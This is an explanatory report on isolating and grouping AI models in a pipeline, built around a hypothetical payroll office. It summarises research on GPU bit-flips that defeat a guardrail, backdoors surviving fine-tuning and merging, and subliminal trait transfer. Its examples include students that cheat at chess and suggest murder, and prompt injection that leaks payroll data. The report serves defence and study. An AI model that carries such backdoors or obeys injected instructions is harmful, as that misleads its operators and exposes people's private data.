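The 75% is calculated from a formula, not measured in complete attacks. The 0.973 in it is the chance of getting the flip, and comes from an earlier study of DDR5, the main memory of ordinary computers. The formula leaves out the chances of landing on the right machine and of crashing the rewriting model. If an attacker managed both one time in ten, the overall rate would fall to 7.5%. Writing the jailbreak also requires access to a model's weights, so an attacker facing a private model would have to write it on an open one and hope that it worked on the private one too.

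*Cascade* establishes that a text filter can fail for reasons unrelated to how well it recognises harmful text. Retraining the guardrail wouldn't stop the bit flip. The operator could instead make the pipeline halt when the rewriting model fails, and run the guardrail on a machine outsiders can't use. Comparing the guardrail's copy of the request with the generator's would catch a changed word, but not a change in how much attention the guardrail gives each word.

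### Which models should share a GPU?

In April 2024, ANSSI recommended reserving GPUs for the AI system and letting models share a GPU only if their sensitivity and security requirements match. Where virtual machines share a GPU, the agency recommended either dedicating the host to the AI system or using hardware such as an IOMMU to restrict access to GPU memory. ANSSI's aim was to prevent data leaks. GPUHammer has since shown that a program on a shared GPU can also damage a model, which is another reason to restrict sharing.

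The cost depends mostly on the size of the operation. Suppose each of the office's four models keeps a GPU busy 20% of the time. They could share one GPU, but if each had different security requirements, the rule would require four, each idle most of the time. In general, splitting a steady workload into G groups requires at most G − 1 extra GPUs, because each group wastes less than one. Three extra GPUs would quadruple the office's hardware but add only 3% for a company that already needs 100. The real cost is somewhat higher because each group also needs spare capacity for its own busy periods.

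As a compromise, some server GPUs can divide their memory among users with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature. Lin and colleagues say this prevents the GPUHammer attack on another user's data by keeping the two users' data out of the same memory bank. Neither this feature nor ANSSI's rule separates models that share a serving program or a prompt cache.

The rule is also too permissive in one respect, because a company might attack another whose data is equally sensitive and whose security requirements are identical. Whether an outsider can run code on the GPU matters at least as much as whether the models' sensitivity matches. The office should therefore keep coding agents and unvetted model files off any GPU that holds payroll data, even if it can't afford four GPUs. Letting the planner and the action model share a GPU is a much smaller risk, provided that error correction is on and neither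 model runs outside code.

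## Do models inherit compromises from the models they are built from?

A model can inherit a compromise from any earlier model that supplied its weights or wrote its training data. Simple backdoors often disappear when developers train the model further, but researchers have built some that survive. In laboratory tests, a model has picked up a backdoor by training on lists of numbers that another model generated. Giving each of the office's models its own GPU would not remove an inherited compromise, because it is already in the model's weights.

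### How one model enters another

Few companies train a language model from scratch. The office would probably download an open model and adapt it in one of several ways.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples, so the new model starts with all the old weights. An adapter leaves the old weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. In the common LoRA method, the software adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", so the student receives data from the teacher but no weights.

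A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A planner might work normally until an email mentions a certain invoice number, then approve whatever payment the email requests. Tests that never include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. Even a small adapter can hold one. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used rank-8 adapters to make models answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The models answered in French for 95.5% of those prompts and for none of the others.

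### Flaws in a file and flaws in behaviour

A model can also carry a flaw unrelated to what it has learned, such as the program Wiz's researchers hid in a pickle file. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced how far such models spread. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the models' exact names and recorded the software packages the matching projects published. On Hugging Face, they followed the tags that name a model's base and searched the code of hosted applications.

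| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone is at risk. The most frequently referenced model, for example, exists only for testing software. But a flagged model that classifies the sentiment of text appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of the 24 had switched to the safer Safetensors format.

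Nguyen and colleagues also examined code that loads the flagged models. Of the 554 places where the loading was relevant to the reported flaw, 553 met the conditions for it. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring code patterns checked the model's origin or integrity. Whether an attacker could exploit a particular case depends on the file and how the program runs.

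In the study, only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent had a parent that was also flagged. Most of the flaws therefore seem to have come from something other than the parent model, although some unflagged parents may not have been scanned.

None of this measures learned backdoors. The study's "backdoor" category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, and no model in the loading analysis belonged to it. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors, the kind of format ANSSI recommends, removes any hidden program but keeps every weight, so any learned backdoor in the weights remains.

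### Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a simple backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that after models were fine-tuned on clean data, one basic type of backdoor worked 0% of the time in a small Qwen model and less than 5% of the time in a small Llama model. Backdoors optimised to persist survived the same fine-tuning.

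A backdoor can also survive training for an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

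*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a more deliberate cleanup. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original remained fully or partly intact, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. (Huang and colleagues count 15, 10 and 19 of these cases, respectively. That totals 44, which fits the 56% figure only if there were 100 experiments, not 115.) Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. When the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's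 success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

That result is promising, but the 56% figure is little evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't install a backdoor. It also comes from one model, and backdoors were harder to erase when the attacker had installed several at once. One cleaned model, examined more closely, still had traces of the original trigger in its middle layers even though the harmful action had stopped.

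### What merging does to a backdoor

Merging starts from models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base. If Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to the base's weights in model i, the standard method is:

```
merged = base + c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂ + … + cₙΔₙ
```

Whoever merges the models chooses the coefficients c. If the office merges three models, each with a coefficient of 0.3, an attacker's change to one of them is added at 30% of its original strength and mixed with the changes from the other two. This could plausibly break a backdoor.

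In 2024, an attack called BadMerging showed that a backdoor can survive when a compromised model is merged with others. It targeted image classifiers and used a visible patch as the trigger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) explains that the attackers prepared the compromised model for merging by training it on blends of clean and poisoned image features.

Language models proved harder to attack this way, since changing one token can alter all the text that follows. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods reached backdoor success rates of about 20%. The researchers raised this to as much as 100% by simulating many possible merging coefficients and contributions from other models, then training the malicious model to withstand the worst of them. The attacker didn't need to know which models the victim would merge or how. Across all their attacks,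 the researchers tested more than 170 merged models and six merging methods.

Testing each model before merging isn't enough either. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, in which models that are harmless on their own form a backdoored model when merged. The office would have to test the merged model, and would still need to guess the trigger to find the backdoor.

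### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning and merging pass on weights, so it is unsurprising that compromises can be inherited this way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which works as follows:

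1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, producing 30,000 answers.
3. A filter removes anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 answers.
4. They fine-tune a student on these answers, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the system prompt.
5. They train a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, then ask both students for their favourite animal.

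In the original study, a student model based on GPT-4.1 chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students also inherited harmful tendencies. When a user said she'd had enough of her husband, one student recommended murdering him.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Suppose that training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d, and that the student still has the original weights. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on a given prompt respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by s:

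```
s = η Jᵀ J d
d · s = η |J d|² ≥ 0
```

Because d · s can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves at least slightly towards it. This holds whatever the prompt is about, so a prompt about numbers can move the student towards a preference for owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs respond differently, so d · s is no longer a square and can be negative.

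The result can be read as a reason to expect the effect, but it covers only small steps and does not predict how strong the trait becomes. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, whereas in the owl experiment only the prompt changed.

### How general is the effect?

In their replication, van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students came to favour three of the ten animals less after being trained to prefer them.

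More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from the teachers with the French backdoor. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others, though they had never seen the trigger or any French in training. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

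These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the single token it outputs but aren't always available to a student. For the French test, the researchers also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. In another test, a student learned only from the output tokens of a different teacher, with 4.5 million training sequences instead of 90,000. The rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

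Early evidence suggested that transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, and Dubiński and colleagues found none from Qwen to Nemotron in a letter-counting test. Tang, Anand and Paulo later found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that an exact match isn't necessary. They compared many small models that differed in initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or design. The table shows how often a student trained on numbers preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

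| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurs, but it is much weaker when the student sees only numbers. Learning from the teacher's probabilities narrowed the gap, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But part of that signal was less hidden, because the probabilities also covered animal names. Removing those names sharply reduced the transfer in a related test.

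Tang and colleagues worked mostly with models far smaller than those in commercial use, and their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training that had damaged the student's language skills. They also produced subliminal learning by training all of a model's weights, which shows that it does not require adapters, despite the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

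### When a pipeline trains on its own output

Suppose the office saves its planner's output and uses it each month to fine-tune all four models, which share a base. If a stranger's email has influenced the planner, the attacker's text may enter the training data, where a careful reviewer might find it. A hidden trait in the planner might also pass to the models through this data, without leaving any sign a reviewer could detect. In the replication, a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 when chance is 0.50.

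The amount of data matters. The student that learned the French backdoor from chosen tokens first showed it after about 3.4 million examples. At 1,000 examples a day, the office would need more than nine years to reach that number, while a company producing a million a day would need less than four days. But the simple preferences in the replication took only 10,000 examples, which the office would have in ten days. These figures come from experiments with lists of numbers, and nobody knows how well they apply to office mail.

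ANSSI strongly recommends against retraining a model directly in production and advises against online learning, in which a model learns in real time from the data it receives. Retraining should instead use selected, tested data and go through the training, deployment and production phases again, each in its separate environment. ANSSI also wants someone to approve retraining, as with other privileged operations.

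This advice works well against an attacker who feeds bad examples to a live model, but less well against subliminal learning, because selecting the data doesn't remove a signal that nobody can see. In that case, the main benefit is time: the office can test the new model before using it and keep the old one as a fallback. The office could also avoid training its action model on output from the mail reader, which any stranger can influence, or use a teacher with a different base model to weaken the transfer.

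### What signatures and provenance records can establish

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. ANSSI recommends using hashes or signatures to protect training data and regularly checking that nobody has altered the model's files. These checks would reveal that an attacker had replaced the planner's weights after the office approved them. They wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already there, and an honest developer can sign a model without knowing it contains a backdoor.

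A provenance record lists where a model came from, including its base model, its training data and any models merged into it. If someone discovers a backdoor in a base model, the office can use these records to find which of its models to retest or withdraw. For distillation, the record has to name the model that generated the data, since a file described only as "number sequences" would look harmless.

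Existing records of a model's origins are incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues found that warnings on a flagged model don't carry over to its derived models or the code that loads them. The tags naming a model's base also depend on what its publisher chooses to declare. Even a complete record would describe only the model's history, not its behaviour.

ANSSI suggests either auditing models trained by untrusted third parties or keeping them out of critical applications. An audit can miss a backdoor trigger that nobody thinks to test, so it is safer not to use such a model as the office's action model. If it were used as the mail reader instead, any stranger who knew the trigger could send it by email, but the mail reader's few permissions would limit what the backdoor could do directly.

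## How should models be grouped by security level and function?

Models belong in the same zone if they need the same protection and combining their functions doesn't give an attacker a new way to do harm. Grouping models this way limits what an attacker can reach after compromising one, but it doesn't remove a backdoor or stop a model from following instructions in a hostile email.

### Four things that set a model's level

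A model's security level depends on the data it learned from or can read, the actions it can take, its exposure to untrusted input, and the value of its weights. Suppose the office uses the same open model for all four jobs but has fine-tuned only the records model, using old payroll questions and answers.

| Model | Data | Actions | Exposure to outsiders' text | Value of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
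| Mail reader | Incoming mail | Writes summaries | Direct | Low |
| Planner | Summaries, pay figures | Assigns tasks | Through summaries | Low |
| Records model | All payroll data | Answers questions | Through the planner's queries | High |
| Action model | Pay statements, addresses | Sends mail, changes records | Through the planner's orders | Low |

Adding these up into one score would be misleading, so it is better to give each model separate levels for confidentiality and integrity. The mail reader and the planner might get the same score, although the mail reader is risky because strangers can write to it and the planner because other models follow its instructions.

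Data and weights mostly determine a model's confidentiality level. Its integrity requirements depend on its actions and exposure. A model that can do more needs more trustworthy input, but its input becomes less trustworthy as more strangers can write to it. The action model is the worst case in the office because it can change payroll records and a stranger's request can reach it through two other models.

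### A model is as sensitive as its training data

ANSSI considers a model to be as sensitive as the data used to design and train it, including data from any later retraining. One reason is "regurgitation", where a model's answer comes close to repeating its training data. If C is the confidentiality level and the model learned from datasets d₁ to dₙ, then:

```
C(weights) = max(C(d₁), C(d₂), …, C(dₙ))
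```

A few payroll records among a million harmless emails therefore raise the whole model to payroll's security level. This may be too strict, since the model may not have memorised any of those records, but the office would have trouble proving that. The office also can't let an employee use only the harmless part of the weights. Software can enforce access rights on documents it adds to a prompt, as ANSSI points out, but not on training data.

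The office would do better to have the records model look up payroll data instead of training on it. The software could then check the user's rights at each lookup, and clearing the prompt would remove the data from the model's input. If training is necessary, ANSSI recommends using only data that the model's users are allowed to see, which for a public service means public data. Anonymising the data can help, but attackers can sometimes identify the people in anonymised records.

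Weights may also need protection for their own sake. ANSSI mentions models for research and national defence, and warns that an attacker who knows a model's parameters may be able to improve other attacks. This hardly matters for the mail reader, because anyone can download the open model it runs on.

### A model is as trustworthy as its least trusted input

For integrity, the lowest level counts instead of the highest. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* recommends trusting a model only as much as the author of the least trusted data it reads. In one example, a prompt combines a developer's fixed text, a user's request and public product reviews. The output then deserves no more trust than a review, because any reviewer might have taken control of it. If I is the integrity level:

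```
I(output) = min(I(input₁), I(input₂), …, I(inputₙ))
```

A model that reads low-level output inherits that level, so a stranger's email can lower all four of the office's models in turn. David Brauchler, head of NCC Group's AI security practice, concludes in his talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that models exposed to untrusted data shouldn't be able to read or write sensitive resources. A model's level should also be no higher than that of the source of its weights, since a backdoor can make a model untrustworthy before it reads anything.

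Under the rule, every stranger counts as a possible attacker, even if the model has a good filter, because filters have a poor record against determined attackers. Simon Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Attackers who could adapt got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A filter is still useful, but the office shouldn't raise a model's level because of it.

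Under the least-trusted-input rule, a model's security level can change from one task to the next. NCC Group recommends changing which functions the model can call to match. Brauchler gives the example of a shopping assistant that looks up the weather and receives an answer containing an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book. The attack fails if the software removes the assistant's access to the purchasing function before the answer enters the prompt.

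### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules

Military computing faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share computers. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports at the research organisation MITRE that described a secure computer mathematically. Their model has two main rules about levels:

- No read up: a program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
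- No write down: a program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.

Stopping a program with a high clearance from writing to public files guards against hidden code that might copy secrets there without the user's knowledge. A hijacked language model poses much the same risk, since it has legitimate access but follows someone else's instructions.

Levels in this security scheme can include categories as well as ranks. To read a file, a program then needs a high enough rank and every category on the file, so an AI model cleared only for payroll can't read equally secret legal files.

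Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, later reversed both rules to protect integrity. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself (no read down) or write to data more trustworthy than itself (no write up). For a flow of data from x to y, the two sets of rules become:

```
Bell–LaPadula:  C(x) ≤ C(y)
Biba:           I(x) ≥ I(y)
```

Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. NCC Group's rule applies much the same idea to prompts.

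Suppose the office assigns low confidentiality and integrity levels to outside mail, the mail reader and the recipients of outgoing mail, and high levels to everything else.

| Flow | Bell–LaPadula | Biba | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mail → mail reader | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |
| Mail reader → planner | Allowed | Forbidden | The planner can't act on emailed requests |
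| Planner → mail reader | Forbidden | Allowed | The planner can't ask about a particular email |
| Payroll data → records model | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |
| Records model ⇄ planner | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |
| Planner → action model | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |
| Action model → payroll data | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |
| Action model → outgoing mail | Forbidden | Allowed | The office can't email pay statements |

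The payroll theft works only if the mail reader can influence the planner and the action model can send mail. The rules prevent both, but they also stop the former employee who wants a pay statement from getting one.

Changing the levels of the models in between wouldn't solve this, because at least one connection on each path must break a rule whatever levels the office chooses. An emailed change of address starts as a stranger's text and ends in the payroll data, but Biba's rules never let integrity rise along a path. A pay statement goes from the payroll data to someone's inbox, which requires a drop in confidentiality that Bell–LaPadula forbids.

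A useful system therefore needs exceptions. Security engineers call an exception that lowers confidentiality declassification and one that raises integrity endorsement. The office can decide where to put the exceptions and have ordinary code or a person check what passes through them. (Neither set of rules protects availability, so the office would also need limits on how many requests a model can make.)

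### Zones and the connections between them

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, offers a practical way to organise such exceptions. Engineers divide a plant into zones with common security requirements and call the connections between zones conduits. For example, a factory might put its safety controllers and its office computers in separate zones, with a conduit that carries production figures to the office but doesn't allow commands back to the controllers.

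The standard rates the protection a zone needs on a scale of 1 to 4, based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. Engineers can set a separate rating for each of seven kinds of requirement, including system integrity, data confidentiality and restricted data flow. The records model and the action model could then both need strong protection, but for different requirements.

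In a model pipeline, a conduit could be an ordinary program that checks each message's sender, type and size. If the conduit passes any text at all, the zones offer little protection against prompt injection, for the same reason that sandboxes alone wouldn't stop the payroll theft.

Extra zones also add work, because someone has to decide what may pass between them. Four zones have 12 possible one-way connections, while ten have 90. Most of these should not exist. To find the dangerous ones, Brauchler suggests a table with the sources of a model's input along the top and the destinations of its output down the side. An engineer then looks for sources an attacker controls that lead to destinations the attacker wants to reach. In the office example, the payroll theft would appear in the cell where outside mail is the source and outgoing mail is the destination.

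### Why equally sensitive models may need separating

Grouping models by security level alone could put the records model and the action model in the same zone, because both need high confidentiality and high integrity. The records model can read everyone's pay and the action model can send mail, so an attacker who got text into that zone could read payroll data and send it out without crossing another boundary.

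In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Each is common in ordinary software, but together they let an attacker instruct an agent to read private data and send it to the attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea to harmful actions other than theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

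- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that could leak its user's inbox to a spammer. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), keep sensitive data away from it (A and C), or let it send only replies that go to trusted recipients or that a human has approved (A and B).

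An agent can also change properties partway through a session if it does so safely. For example, it could search the internet first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. Text from a hostile website might still be in its prompt, but the agent could not send internal data out.

### Objections to the Rule of Two

Willison considers the rule the best practical advice available while there are no reliable defences, but he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, because a stranger's text can make it change something. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

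Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes property B very broad. An agent that posts to a company's public account would probably have B, even though everything on the account is public. Developers therefore have to work out which systems matter before they can count an agent's properties.

A more serious problem for pipelines is that the rule counts the properties of only one agent in one session. In the office, the mail reader has A, the records model has B, and the action model has B and C. Each model seems to pass, but the connected system has all three properties and can carry out the payroll theft. The office could fix this by assigning A to every model that receives text derived from a stranger's email, as NCC Group's rule implies. The action model would then have all three properties and need supervision.

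Starting a new session is also not enough if the attack is in a stored file. The false payroll entry would still be there when the records model opened the file in a clean session on Friday. The office would have to treat that file as untrusted input, even though it came from the office's own database.

Meta acknowledges that human approval can also fail, because a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta also says the rule doesn't sufficiently protect against excessive privileges, agents' own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule only partly covers backdoors in a model's weights, because a backdoor's trigger could occur in trustworthy input.

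### Official guidance on separation

ANSSI's April 2024 guide recommends putting an AI system in one or more dedicated logical zones, so that an attacker who compromises it can't easily move to other systems. The organisation should document and approve every connection to other applications. It should also encrypt and filter the traffic, authenticate each connection, check that it is authorised, and log it. Development environments need the same level of security as production.

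ANSSI says critical actions, including creating a privileged user and changing the network's configuration, need human approval. It also strongly recommends limiting or prohibiting the automation of even less critical actions when uncontrolled input, such as an email, triggers them. This recommendation covers the office's automatic replies to former employees, so the office would at least need to limit what those replies can contain and where they can go.

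These zones mainly separate the AI system from the rest of the organisation. The office could put all four models in one zone and still comply, although ANSSI's rule on shared graphics processors would require some of them to run on different hardware.

ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, later wrote a joint paper on zero trust, an approach in which software checks every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) dates its publication to 12 August 2025, but mistakenly names the French data protection authority, CNIL, as the co-author. Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a Colombian university's catalogue entry for the paper, lists its six principles. The office could apply them as follows:

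- Authentication and authorisation: give each model its own credential and check it at every call.
- Input and output restrictions: limit what may pass between zones.
- Sandboxing: run the mail reader where it can't reach the payroll disk.
- Monitoring, reporting and controlling: record messages between zones and be able to stop a model.
- Threat intelligence: update the restrictions when researchers publish new attacks.
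- Awareness: teach clerks what a hostile request looks like before asking them to approve actions.

ANSSI's web page presenting *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) emphasises limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical ones. The principles don't prescribe specific technologies, so the office still has to choose its own levels and zones.

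In 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended separate roles, which is closer to grouping by function. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends starting with the assets that most need protection and dividing the network into many small zones (microsegmentation).

### Separate copies on separate networks

The strictest separation uses a separate copy of the model for each security level. Governments keep networks of different classification apart and can install a copy on each. Microsoft, for example, announced in 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on a cloud without internet access for US intelligence agencies. Users on a public network can't query the secret copy because they have no connection to it.

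Each copy needs its own hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so copies on three networks take up 420 GB before they process any prompts. Each network also needs spare capacity for busy periods.

Maintaining the separate copies may well cost more than the memory they use. Staff have to carry every update to each network and test it there, so the more isolated copies tend to fall behind. If the secret copy makes an error, the log may contain secret data that the model's developers aren't allowed to see. If staff fine-tune the secret copy on secret data, its weights become secret under ANSSI's rule, so they can't copy the improvement to the other networks.

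New weights can move up to the secret network without breaking Bell–LaPadula's rules. Biba's rules forbid this if the weights come from a less trusted source, because they could carry an undetected backdoor. Separate networks don't isolate models on the same network from one another, so an agency still needs zones within each network.

### Grouping the office's four models

The office should give each model its own zone, but it doesn't need four networks. It can also lower the planner's confidentiality level by sending pay statements straight from the records model to the action model, so that payroll data never has to pass through the planner.

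| Zone | Model | Confidentiality | Integrity | Properties under Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Mail reader | Low | Low | A |
| Planning | Planner | Low | High | None directly |
| Records | Records model | High | High | B |
| Action | Action model | High | High | B and C |

Intake is separate from planning because strangers can influence anything the mail reader writes. The mail reader sends a short form with a case number and a type of request from a fixed list, rather than a summary. Ordinary code rejects anything else, and a website login identifies the employee making the request. A hijacked mail reader could still choose the wrong type of request, but it couldn't add an instruction or an address.

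The boundary between planning and records keeps payroll data out of the planner. The planner sends a request for one employee's statement and receives only "ready" or "failed". This reply technically breaks Bell–LaPadula's rules, since it passes from high confidentiality to low, but it carries at most one bit. A compromised records model would need about 20 replies to reveal a salary below one million, so the office should limit the number of requests. Because the planner holds no payroll data, it can send questions to the mail reader without the risk of including anyone's pay.

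The records model and the action model have the same levels, so they are separated only because their functions differ. Ordinary code passes one statement to the action model for each approved request. An attacker who took over the action model could steal the statements that passed through it, but couldn't ask for the whole payroll file.

The action zone also has a boundary with the outside world, where ordinary code declassifies a statement by allowing the action model to send it only to the address on file for the employee it concerns. A clerk must approve changes to addresses and bank details, because a well-formed request can still be fraudulent.

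This arrangement makes the system less flexible. If a former employee asks why their pay fell last year, the planner can't answer because it has no access to the email or the figures, so a clerk would have to handle the question. If four zones were too expensive, the office could combine planning and action, since the action model already carries out the planner's orders. But the planner would then share a zone with pay statements, and the office would again have to restrict what it sends to the mail reader.

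## How can untrusted content be read without letting it direct the system?

A system can use untrusted content without following instructions in it if the model that reads the content has no tools and the model that plans the work never sees it. The short form that the office's mail reader now sends keeps strangers' words away from the planner but discards almost everything in the email. Developers can keep more of the email by letting the planner handle text it can't see, as a clerk forwards a sealed envelope.

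### Handling an email without seeing it

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes instructions from the user, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes it may turn hostile at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes text to where it is needed.

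Suppose a clerk asks the office's system to summarise the latest email. The planner is the privileged model and the mail reader is the quarantined one.

1. The planner orders the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and tells the planner only that $VAR1 is ready.
3. The planner orders a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into the mail reader's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
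5. The planner orders the controller to display $VAR2.
6. The controller shows the clerk the summary.

If the email contains a request for the payroll file, the mail reader may try to follow it, but the most it can do is write a misleading summary. The planner's prompt contains only the clerk's request and two variable names, regardless of what is in the email.

Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if ordinary code can check that it is harmless, for instance because it is one category from a fixed list. The mail reader's form relies on this exception.

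Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It complicates the software, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A hostile summary could also trick the clerk, perhaps into pasting private data into a website.

### When only the address is false

The dual-model design protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. Suppose the clerk asks the system to send Ben, a former employee, his pay statement at the address given in an email thread. The planner has the mail reader find the address and tells the controller to send the statement there. If a stranger has added a hostile message to the thread, the mail reader may return the stranger's address. The controller would then send Ben's statement to the stranger, even though the system took only the steps the clerk asked for.

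Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, before either model reads any untrusted text. For the clerk's request, the program might look like this:

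```
thread    = find_thread("Ben's address")
address   = quarantined_model("Find Ben's address", thread, type=EmailAddress)
statement = get_pay_statement(employee=214)
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It labels each value with its source and who may read it. The thread is labeled as outside mail, and so is the address, because the quarantined model extracted it from the thread. The statement is labeled as payroll data that only Ben and the payroll staff may read.

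Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy for sending mail might be:

```
before send_email(to, attachment):
    if to is a known address and its owner may read attachment:
        send
    else:
        ask the clerk
```

The interpreter prompts the clerk because the stranger's address is unknown. It would do the same for any unknown address, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The type check alone wouldn't have helped, because the stranger's address is a valid email address. That check only prevents the quarantined model from returning a paragraph of instructions in place of an address.

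The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the office's own computer. The company providing the larger planning model would then see only the clerk's request. But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and a carelessly written policy can allow the theft.

### AgentDojo and CaMeL's results

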